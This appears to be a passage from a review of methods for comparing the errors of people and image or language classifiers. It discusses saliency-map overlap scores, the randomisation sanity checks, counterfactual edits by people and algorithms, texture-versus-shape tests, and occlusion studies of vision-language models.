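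Das and colleagues preferred the second version because new participants answered most accurately from its pictures (79 percent, against 75 for the first version and 71 for the third). That choice suited their purpose, but the second version can't produce a map like the unfinished one from the person who counted two players. A study of shared errors needs such maps because they record what someone had uncovered when they gave a wrong answer.

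### Scoring the overlap

Boggust and colleagues devised Shared Interest to compare saliency maps with human annotations across whole datasets. It needs two regions: G, the region a person marked, and S, the region the saliency map picked out. Because most maps give each pixel a score, the researcher first has to choose a cut-off, such as one standard deviation above the average. Three measures then describe how the regions overlap, where |G| is the size of G, G ∩ S is the part they have in common, and G ∪ S is everything in either:

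- overlap relative to both regions (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Imagine a photograph of a wolf in the snow, divided into 100 squares, with the wolf in a box of 20 squares. A network calls it a dog. If the salient region has 60 squares and includes the whole box, the regions have 20 squares in common. IoU is 20/60 = 0.33, ground truth coverage is 20/20 = 1, and saliency coverage is 20/60 = 0.33. The network used the wolf and a lot of snow. Other salient regions give other patterns, which Boggust and colleagues name as follows when the answer is wrong:

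| Salient region | In common | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 squares, mostly wolf | 18 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Confuser |
| 4 squares of the wolf's face | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Insufficient subset |
| 60 squares, wolf and snow | 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | Context confusion |
| 15 squares of a sledge behind the wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Distractor |

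There are four matching patterns for correct answers. A high IoU with a correct answer, for example, is "human aligned".

In three of the paper's four examples of wrong answers, the network identified something that was arguably in the picture, so the fault lies largely with the label. The confuser is a photograph labeled "moped" that the network classified as "motor scooter". The distractor shows another moped, in front of a church, and the network classified the photograph as "church". The insufficient subset shows a shopping cart with two whippets in it, and the network classified the photograph as "whippet". In the context confusion, the network classified a trailer truck beside a field as a harvester, which is the only clear mistake of the four.

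For shared errors, the main problem is G. Boggust and colleagues define G as the features that were important to a person's decision, but for these photographs they used boxes that mark where the object is. Nobody in the study classified the photographs. A person who mistakes the wolf for a dog may have done so because of the sledge behind it. In that case, the network with the distractor pattern, which scores zero, would have used the same evidence as the person, while the network with the confuser pattern, which scores 0.82, would have used different evidence.

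G can also be too narrow for correct answers. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a model for recognising melanoma, and some of its maps extended past the edge of the mole, which lowered the saliency coverage. The dermatologist found these cases especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible pigment. But the dermatologist lost all trust in the model after seeing how many of its answers relied on skin away from the mole or on objects in the picture.

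Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a dataset to measure how often a model's evidence falls where people would expect it. They tested this on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the top left corner. They trained one network on images where each digit had its own square colour, and another on images with random colours. Both networks were right at least 98 percent of the time on test images with matching colours, but the first network's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 percent when the colours were random.

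The saliency maps could distinguish the networks without that second test. The most important pixel was on the digit in only 4.8 percent of images for the network that had learned the colours, compared with 69.9 percent for the other. This is good evidence that maps can expose a shortcut. G is rough, though, since even the sound network's most important pixel was off the digit in 30 percent of images. That is not necessarily a fault, because the black gaps in a 3 distinguish it from an 8.

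### Comparisons of people and networks

The early comparisons found that networks and people used rather different parts of the image, though some of the numbers need careful reading. Das and colleagues compared their human maps with two models for answering questions about pictures, which assign attention weights to parts of the image as they compute an answer. They ranked the cells of each map by importance and correlated the ranks:

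| Compared with human maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.62 |
| A model of where people look when viewing freely | 0.50 |
| A plain spot in the centre of the image | 0.46 |
| The best question-answering model | 0.26 |

The free-viewing model beat the question-answering models even though it didn't have the question, because people's maps favour the centre of the picture, where the subject of the question usually is. Das and colleagues therefore removed the human maps that correlated positively with a central spot. On the remaining maps, the free-viewing model's correlation with people's maps fell to −0.06 and the best question-answering model's fell to 0.11, which put the question-answering model ahead but still barely related to what people had uncovered.

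Fel and colleagues compared ClickMe maps with the gradient maps of 84 image networks, and found that the most accurate networks matched people less well than some less accurate ones. They divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human group, so a score of 100 percent would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The best match, DenseNet-121, scored 38 percent. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly but scored only 22 percent, the same as a network with 63 percent accuracy. Favouring the centre of the image again gave a fairly good match, and only half of the networks did better than an average click map that was the same for every picture.

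Fel and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because accurate networks increasingly exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. They also consider whether these networks have become better than people at the task, though noisy labels make this hard to judge. Part of the decline could also come from the maps, if plain gradients describe some network designs better than others.

They then trained four networks to match the human maps. During ordinary training, a network receives a penalty for wrong answers. Fel and colleagues added a second penalty for the difference between the network's gradient map and the human click map for the same picture:

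total penalty = classification error + λ × difference between the maps

The number λ sets how much the maps matter. The researchers put both maps on the same scale, kept only the above-average parts, and compared them at several levels of blur. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its accuracy rose by about 4 percent.

Because this training rewarded the network for producing human-looking gradient maps, those maps are no longer independent evidence that it works like a person. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which people and networks judged whether a picture contained an animal when only some of its important parts were visible. As more of the picture was shown, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human way than it had before retraining, although its training had not included this task.

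*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the finding that networks become less humanlike as they become more accurate, citing the same three sets of human data. The networks in the original study date from 2022 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current models.

### The same people, measured differently

How human a network looks depends heavily on how the researchers measured the people. Müller and colleagues kept the most highlighted 5 percent of each map and calculated how much of that area two maps had in common:

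| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Drawings and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary gaze and drawings | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Two areas of this size placed at random would overlap by about 0.05, so the drawings and Grad-CAM overlapped no more than expected by chance in landscapes. Even people's gaze and drawings, which came from the same 25 people, overlapped by only 0.17 in landscapes. For lighthouses and windmills, however, Grad-CAM matched people's drawings almost as well as their own gaze did.

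The result depends on the statistic as much as on the task. When Müller and colleagues correlated the complete maps instead of comparing the top 5 percent, the correlation in landscapes was 0.55 between drawings and Grad-CAM, and 0.40 between drawings and the same people's gaze. The two measures probably differ because the drawings and Grad-CAM maps covered the same broad stretch of sand or wheat but peaked in different spots. A researcher could use the top 5 percent comparison to argue that people and the network have nothing in common in landscapes, or use the correlation to argue that the network is closer to people's drawings than their own gaze is.

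*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* tested the maps in another way. Its researchers blacked out each of the 60 photographs except for the 5 percent that one map had ranked highest, and had both people and the network classify what was left. The maps came from deliberate gaze, drawings, Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient method that scores whole segments of an image. Twenty-four people saw a word such as "windmill" and then had to say whether the visible piece matched it. The network chose among 365 kinds of scene, and the researchers counted it as right if the correct one was among its top five. For the 20 photographs of lighthouses and windmills, the results were:

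| Source of the visible 5 percent | Errors by people | Correct by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaze | 4.0% | 35% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

The network recognised 16 of the 20 photographs from the areas people had drawn, but only 6 from the areas Grad-CAM highlighted to explain the network's own decisions. Either the saliency maps missed some of the network's best evidence, or the black mask disturbed the network. The gaze results suggest that the mask was at least part of the problem. The gaze areas and drawn areas showed much the same content, and people did equally well with both, but the network did far worse with the gaze areas, perhaps because they were scattered blobs instead of one connected area.

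Grad-CAM and XRAI also disagreed, even though both were applied to the same decisions by the same network. The order reversed for indoor scenes, where people made errors on 6 percent of the Grad-CAM pieces and 16 percent of the XRAI pieces. Someone who used only one method could easily mistake a property of the method for a property of the network.

None of these studies analysed shared errors separately. In the experiments by Das and colleagues and in the clicking games, people marked evidence to help someone reach the right answer. Müller and colleagues' participants could press the wrong key, but the researchers pooled everyone's maps and computed the Grad-CAM maps for the correct class. The follow-up reports average error rates for people and for the network without matching their errors picture by picture. Boggust and colleagues sorted only models' errors, and Bang and colleagues compared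 models with annotations.

Researchers could study this directly with existing equipment. They could record people's gaze as they classify difficult pictures, select the pictures on which a person and a network gave the same wrong answer, and compute the network's saliency map for that wrong class. They could then check whether the map matches the person's gaze as closely as the gaze of two people who made the same mistake matches each other's.

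### From a match to shared evidence

Even with those maps, a person and a network can use different evidence from the same highlighted region. If both maps highlight the wolf's head, the person may have relied on the shape of the ears and the network on the texture of the fur. Bang and colleagues placed their coloured square away from the digit so that the maps could separate the two cues. If they had coloured the digit itself, both networks' maps could have highlighted it, one because of its colour and the other because of its shape. Fel and colleagues also warn that two observers who select the same regions may not use them in the same way.

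A mismatch is also ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* lists three possible causes: the network used unsuitable areas, the saliency method misidentified the areas the network used, or people were wrong about which areas matter. The second is a serious possibility. The paper describes a 2023 study by Liu and others in which maps of human eye movements identified what mattered to a network better than four saliency methods did. That network may have been more like people than its saliency maps suggested.

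Maps are most useful when the competing cues are far apart, like the scanner mark and the shadow on the invented X-ray. If the model instead relied on the shadow's brightness and the radiologist on its ragged edge, the maps would probably look alike.

### The randomisation tests

One way to catch an unfaithful method is to check whether its maps change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. They randomized the whole network at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time, and compared the maps from before and after. In their example, the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its gradient map is the pair of weights. If the weights change from 3 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 2, the more important input switches from the first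 to the second, so a map that stayed the same would not be describing the model.

The second test retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise which label goes with which image, so a method that depends on what the network learned about the classes should produce different maps for it than for the original network.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that some popular methods produce maps that don't depend on the network's weights or its training data. It names guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the layers, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Such maps are particularly troubling for comparisons with people. A method that only traces the edges in a picture will highlight objects, and people mark objects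 too, so the maps could agree well with human maps even if the network had learned nothing.

Later work disputed how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods using unmodified gradients produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. For one of these methods, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero after only the last layer was randomized. But the paper also suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map may therefore change because of this noise, and such a change is little evidence of whether the original map was right.

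*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the stronger objection that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The pictures may have partly caused the original failures, and the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation.

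*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new type of image network. It found that the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomising the weights was low, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern would also pass the test.

The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* may well be accurate, but confirming this would require a task where researchers know the correct map in advance, like the coloured squares or the pictures with a digit and a shape. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody knows the correct map for ordinary photographs.

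## Comparing the changes that would correct the error

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a saliency map because it is itself an input, so anyone can run the model on it and see whether the answer changes. It can also explain a negative answer, such as a classifier's failure to find a tumour in a scan. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses it this way.

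When a person and a model make the same error, the useful counterfactual is a change to the input that would correct it. Suppose both read a handwritten 5 as a 3. If lengthening the stroke at the top left would correct both of them, they probably relied on the same part of the digit.

### Finding the smallest change

In ordinary training, an algorithm holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the answers are right. Wachter and colleagues do the opposite: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the network gives the desired answer. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, write the quantity to minimise as:

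(b(I′) − p)² + λ|I − I′|

Here I is the original image and I′ the edited one. The network gives the desired answer a probability of b(I′), and p is the probability the researcher wants, so the first term stays large until the network is convinced. The second term adds up the changes to all the pixels, and λ sets how heavily they count. (In the original paper λ multiplies the first term instead, and the algorithm raises it until the output is close enough to the target.)

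In an example where p is 1, two edits could turn the misread 3 into a 5. A smudge raises the probability of "5" to 0.55 at a distance of 4, while redrawing the top of the digit raises it to 0.99 at a distance of 40. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.24 for the smudge and 0.40 for the redrawing, so the smudge is chosen because its total is lower. Reducing λ to 0.001 changes the totals to 0.21 and 0.04, and the redrawing is chosen instead.

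How distance is measured matters just as much. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for the smallest change that would give one weak student an average prediction. With squared distances, this change raised the grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 and the exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. With absolute distances, scaled by how much each quantity usually varies, it left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. The network and the student were the same both times, so when a person's correction differs from a model's, the distance formula may be the reason.

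Features that an edit leaves unchanged may also have affected the prediction. In this example, the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network made the predictions.

### Edits that people can't see

The smallest change to an image that corrects a network's error is often too faint for a person to notice. For example, a network might multiply each of 800 greyscale pixels by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, add up the results, and change its answer when the total rises by 4. Changing 8 pixels by the full range from black to white can raise the total by 4 (8 × 0.5), and so can changing all 800 pixels by 1 percent of that range (800 × 0.01 × 0.5). The absolute changes add up to 8 in both cases, but the squared changes add up to 8 for the visible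 edit and only 0.08 for the faint one, so a method that minimizes squared distance will choose the faint one.

Researchers call such edits adversarial perturbations and usually study them as a way to fool a network. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the edited images fool networks because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. These edits are useless for studying a shared error, because the edited image would look the same to a person who misread the original.

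Later methods therefore also require the edited image to look real. Delaney and colleagues describe three of them:

- CEM-PN uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It penalises edited images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, since they are unlike anything in the training data.
- VLK does this too, and also pulls the image towards a prototype of the desired class. It computes the prototype by averaging the compressed forms of the five nearest images in that class.
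- Revise compresses the image to a short list of numbers and changes those in small steps, while a generative model draws the result, until the network's answer changes. The drawing can differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the error.

Newer image generators have improved the edited images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) also searches through a generator's compressed representation, and it scores how much each describable feature of the image changed. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, and lets the user switch named concepts on and off. Its method changed the classifier's answer on photographs of faces at least as often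 as earlier methods did, and the edited faces looked more like the originals.

According to *Looking in the mirror* (2025), even some methods that generate realistic images often produce counterfactuals that don't match how the model decides. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives three criteria for a good visual counterfactual, though they can conflict: people must be able to notice and understand the change, each edit should ideally alter a single concept, and each image should have several edits, to reveal all the features the model uses.

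### Misread digits and doodles

Delaney and colleagues tested whether people correct a misclassified image the way the algorithms do. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The digit network classified 98.93 percent of its test images correctly, and the doodle network 97.02 percent. The researchers then chose 50 misclassified digits and 30 misclassified doodles at random.

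Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and another five edited the doodles in a pilot study. They saw each image with the network's wrong label and the correct one, and could draw or erase with a cursor. Half of the digit group had to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed". Four algorithms edited the same images: CEM-PN, VLK, Revise and Min-Edit (the method of Wachter and colleagues).

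People made much larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. Revise changed the digits even more than people did as measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, and about as much as measured by the sum of squared changes. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, gave F(4,45) = 331.81 for absolute changes and 314.14 for squared changes on the digits, and F(3,26) = 107.03 and 123.62 on the doodles. With five groups of 50 digits, the 45 should be 245, so the exact values are doubtful, but differences this large would remain after a correction.

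Asking people for the smallest possible change made their edits significantly smaller, but still larger than those of the algorithms that aim for minimal change.

The researchers also measured how typical each edited image was of its correct class. In the table, the first number in each cell is for digits and the second for doodles:

| Measure | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | VLK | Revise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
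| Network's confidence in the right label (higher is better) | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| Variation in that confidence (lower is better) | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Rebuilding error (lower is better) | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Density of similar images (higher is better) | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
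| Value as training examples, percent (higher is better) | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 | 50.05 / 55.98 |

For the first two measures, the researchers ran the network many times with random parts switched off. The third divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the correct class by the error of one trained on the wrong class. The fourth compares how closely other images surround the edited one with how closely they surround its neighbours. For the last, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the edited images, and the score is its accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on computed prototypes.

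The clearest difference is in the network's confidence, which was 0.94 for people's digits and only 0.62 for Min-Edit's, because Min-Edit stops soon after the answer changes. Results on the other measures are more mixed. Revise had the best density score for both kinds of image, and VLK's digits were almost as good for training as people's. Revise also had the lowest variation for doodles, but average confidence was only 0.16, so the low variation reflects consistently low confidence.

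Finally, Delaney and colleagues compared the edited images with prototypes of the correct class. They counted two images as close if training on either would push the network's weights in the same direction. For both digits and doodles, people's edits were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, for example, people added rotor blades, while most of the algorithms changed a few pixels and Revise failed to produce an edit.

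Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make meaningful changes that bring an image closer to a typical member of its class. They may be right, but the task also pushed people to make such changes. An algorithm can test each edit on the network and stop when the answer changes, but someone who doesn't know when that will happen is safest drawing an unmistakable 5. People also had a pen and an eraser, which are no use for changing hundreds of pixels by 1 percent each.

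The researchers averaged everyone's responses to an image before comparing them with the algorithms' edits. If they averaged the drawings pixel by pixel, the averaging can't explain why people's edits were larger, because an average drawing is never further from the original than the individual drawings are on average. But it could have made people's edits look more typical, since unusual strokes would fade.

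The main limit of this evidence when applied to shared errors is that the participants knew the correct label from the start, so they were explaining the network's mistake and not one they had made themselves. Someone who mistook the 5 for a 3 might have needed only a slightly longer stroke to see it correctly, but a person who already knows it is a 5 can't easily judge how much longer the stroke had to be.

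### Edits to text

Text largely avoids the problem of invisible edits because readers can see every changed word. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa without making unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others added a hint of sarcasm or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

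Two workers revised each review to reverse its verdict, and they mostly changed different parts of it. Of the places that either worker changed, an average of 25.5 percent were changed by both. This overlap fell from 41.6 percent for the shortest reviews to 16.2 percent for the longest.

A simple linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews was right on 80 percent of original reviews but only 51 percent of revised ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned that words such as "romantic" suggest a good review and "horror" a bad one, and the workers had not changed those words. The accuracy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, fell only from 87.4 to 82.2 percent. Both are much older than current language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

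A classifier can also fail on revised reviews without using a shortcut. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that human editors may change only some of the features that matter. If a worker changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" but leaves "I laughed throughout", the review still contains some evidence for a classifier's positive label.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, automated this kind of editing. Their program hides the words that most affect the classifier's answer, and a language model fills the gaps with text that fits the opposite label. The program tries hiding more or fewer words, keeps the most promising versions, and stops when the classifier changes its answer. It changed the classifier's answer on every film review they tested.

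Ross and colleagues compared the program's edits with human ones on 76 reviews. People's edits amounted to 14.9 percent of the review's length and the program's to 17.9 percent. The program also changed 29.8 percent of the original words that people changed. Ross and colleagues conclude that people and the program generally change different parts of the text.

However, two people may not agree much better than that. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, agreement between workers was 19.3 percent, counting only replaced words. If both workers replaced the same number of words, each would have replaced about 32 percent of the words the other did, which is close to the 29.8 percent for people and the program. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reviews and editors, but it gives little reason to think that people's edits match the program's less than they match each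 other's. The 76 reviews also exclude those where the human edit didn't change the classifier's answer, which are the cases where people and the classifier differed most.

Individual edits are more revealing. In one enthusiastic review, the program changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier then classified it as negative. People change ratings too, but few readers would think such an enthusiastic review was negative because of its score.

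Another edit corrected a real mistake in a reading test. In the story, a man called Mark goes up once in a friend's small plane and thanks him for "those two trips", explaining that they were his first and his last. The model answered "twice" when asked how often Mark went up, but it gave the right answer after the program removed the joke about two trips. Ross and colleagues suggest that the model may not understand non-literal language. A person who skimmed the story might also answer "twice", but the researchers did not test whether the same edit would correct that person's answer.

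### Exchanging the edits

A direct test of a shared error would check whether edits that correct the model also correct people, and vice versa. The researcher would start with inputs on which people and a model had separately given the same wrong answer, find an edit that corrects the model, and show the edited version to people who made the error. The researcher would then find an edit that corrects those people and run the model on that version.

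The edit that would correct a person's error is harder to find than the one that would correct the model's. An algorithm can test thousands of versions of an image on the same network, but a person who has learned that the image shows a 5 will keep seeing a 5. Some people would therefore have to propose edits, and the researcher would test them on others who had misread the original and didn't know the answer.

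People also change their minds on a second look. Suppose 120 people have misread a 5 as a 3. Forty see the original again, forty see it with an irrelevant edit of the same size, and forty see it with the model's edit. If 10, 10 and 28 people in these groups, respectively, now answer "5", the model's edit has corrected about 18 people beyond those who would have changed their answer anyway. Participants should not know that a model produced the edit, because they may trust it even when it is wrong. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed the advice of an app for diabetics even when it was wrong.

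There are four possible outcomes:

| Model's edit corrects people | People's edit corrects the model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both relied on the same cue |
| Yes | No | People respond to the model's cue, but the model ignores theirs |
| No | Yes | The model responds to people's cue, but people ignore the model's |
| No | No | They relied on different cues |

Success in both directions would be strong evidence only if the edits were small. If someone redraws the whole digit as a perfect 5, nearly any reader will recognise it, whatever cue misled them before. The edits in the study by Delaney and colleagues would often have this problem, because people drew such typical digits. Even a small edit can correct a person and a network for different reasons. A longer stroke might correct the person because of its shape and the network because it adds ink. Ross and colleagues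 describe a stricter kind of minimal edit, in which no part of the edit would change the answer by itself. Their program can't guarantee that its edits meet this standard, but edits that did would be less likely to work for two different reasons.

If only the model's edit corrects the error for both people and the model, people may have more ways to recognise the digit. For example, either a longer stroke or a sharper corner might be enough for people, while the model responds only to the stroke. An edit that sharpened the corner would then correct people's answer but leave the model's unchanged.

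The reverse case can arise when the model also uses a cue that means nothing to people. The instructions for a user study in *iFlip* (2026) give the example of a model that labels a sentence about a company's lower profits "this quarter" as business news, but as sports news when the phrase becomes "this sports quarter". Few people would change their answer. With images, the researcher would first have to check that people could see the model's edit, since an invisible edit would also leave their answer unchanged.

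If neither the edit that corrects the human nor the one that corrects the model works on the other, the shared error was probably a coincidence, as with the radiologist who relied on a shadow's ragged edge and the model that relied on a scanner mark. But several edits might correct each of them, and the researcher may have picked two that don't match. Trying several edits per input, each changing one thing, would reduce that risk.

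No study has turned up that takes errors shared by a model and a human and tests each one's corrections on the other, though some have done part of this. Kaushik and colleagues gave human edits to models, but those edits changed what the right answer was. Delaney and colleagues ran people's corrections through the networks that had made the errors, and the high confidence scores suggest that most of the corrections worked. They did not show the algorithms' corrections to people who had misread the same images.

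Other researchers have shown people images edited by models. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes to an image can strongly alter which category people see in it when the changes come from networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but not when they come from ordinary networks. So an ordinary network's edit may fail to correct people even when a more robust network's edit would succeed. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to enhance training pictures for people learning new categories and to choose pictures of suitable difficulty. The learners became more accurate on unaltered pictures. However, neither study started from errors that people and a model shared.

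Image generators can also supply inputs that are easy to misread. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used a diffusion model to draw digits on the boundary between two of a network's classes, such as 3 and 5, and 246 people named them in 123,000 trials. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) did the same for facial expressions, with 66 people and 1,678 images. Digits that both people and the network misread would be good starting points for an exchange, if each had a correct answer. Delaney and colleagues have published their participants' edits, so a researcher could find which of the 50 digits other people misread and show those people the algorithms' corrections.

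## Experiments that change the input

An edit can be informative even if it doesn't correct an error. A researcher can choose a cue in advance, change it for both a person and a model, and see whether their answers change. The researcher might hide part of a picture, blur it, give an object a new texture or, as in some studies of mammograms, filter out fine detail.

The result of changing an input is better evidence than a match between a saliency map and a gaze map, since either map may misrepresent the decision behind it. If covering a wolf's ears changes an answer from "dog" to "wolf", the ears probably contributed to the mistake, whatever the maps highlight. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar argument about methods that read a model's internal activity. These methods can show that a model has registered information, but to find out whether the model used it,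 a researcher has to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also give a person and a model the same test, by asking both the same question about the same altered picture, whereas they can compute gradients only for the model.

Covering the ears also adds a black patch, so the researcher needs a control that covers an equally large but irrelevant part of the image. Even if both answers change only when the ears are covered, this doesn't show that the person and the model reason in the same way, because they may have used the cue differently.

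### Texture against shape

The best-known experiments that change the input put two conflicting cues in the same picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and others, 2019) tested people and the neural network ResNet-50 on pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50 about 22 percent. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class. It now chose the shape about 81 percent of the time, so its original preference for texture came largely from the training pictures, not the network's design.

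This design suits the study of shared errors because researchers can infer the cause of a wrong answer. If a person and a network both call the cat an elephant, the skin is almost certainly why, since nothing else in the picture suggests an elephant. If both gave the same answer for an ordinary photograph of a cat, researchers could infer very little about the cause. But Geirhos and others compared overall preferences and did not analyse the pictures that people and networks both got wrong.

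Gavrikov and others repeated the test in 2024 on vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. Many of these models preferred shape more than the image networks inside them did, but none came close to people's 96 percent. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move the preference for shape anywhere from 49 to 72 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures may not describe current ones. The effect of the prompt still means that a preference for texture may depend on both the model and the question, so a fair comparison has to ask the person the same question.

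### Hiding part of a scene

Vision-language models can describe a whole scene, so it is harder to tell whether changing the picture changed the answer. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, handled this by measuring how much the description changed. They compared people with nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures. Half were everyday photographs from the standard MS-COCO collection. The others were film frames that research assistants chose because understanding them requires reasoning about social behaviour. Twenty people described each picture, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the reference description.

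The researchers then made three versions of each picture, each with a soft-edged black patch covering about a third of it in a different position. Sixty people described the masked pictures, 20 for each position, and each person saw only one version of any picture. The models described all three versions. To compare two descriptions, the researchers had a language model turn each into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. A region was important if hiding it made the description very different from the original.

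One film frame shows people fleeing a burning town while a woman looks back. When part of the frame was hidden, a person described "a woman looking to the right in the middle of a busy street", and Google's Gemini described a woman in a red and white dress looking to the right. Neither mentioned the fire any more. The 2017 model didn't mention the fire even when the whole frame was visible.

Murlidaran and Eckstein use the term spatial dependence error for a picture on which a model and people relied on different regions. They correlate the model's three similarity scores with people's scores, and compare the result with the average correlation between people. If it is two standard deviations lower, the picture counts as an error. In this invented example, a low score means that hiding the region changed the description a lot:

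| Region hidden | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

People and model A both depend mostly on the middle, and their scores correlate at 0.97. Model B depends mostly on the left, and its scores correlate with people's at −0.50. If the correlations between people average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so only model B, whose correlation is below that, has made a spatial dependence error.

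The five newest models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, described both kinds of picture about as well as the top-ranked people did. They rarely overlooked, misidentified or invented an important object, or left out one they had recognised. These errors were all common in the four older models, especially on film frames. Spatial dependence errors were the exception. Murlidaran and Eckstein describe their rate as falling over the years on film frames, staying about the same on everyday photographs, and remaining significant for the newest models.

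A current model can therefore describe a scene as well as a person does while depending on a different part of it. Spatial dependence errors were also associated with the smallest drop in quality. Similarity to the best human description averaged 0.71 for descriptions without any error, 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those with an invented object. The older models made more errors of every kind, so the drop to 0.56 may have a cause other than the spatial dependence errors.

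The measure is rough because each correlation rests on only three scores. Two unrelated sets of three scores will have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven, so a model can appear to match people by luck. The cut-off can also be so low that no model could fall below it. If people's correlations on a picture average only 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the cut-off is −1.1, but no correlation can be lower than −1. The human scores for the three regions also come from different people, so the study doesn't show which regions any one person relied on.

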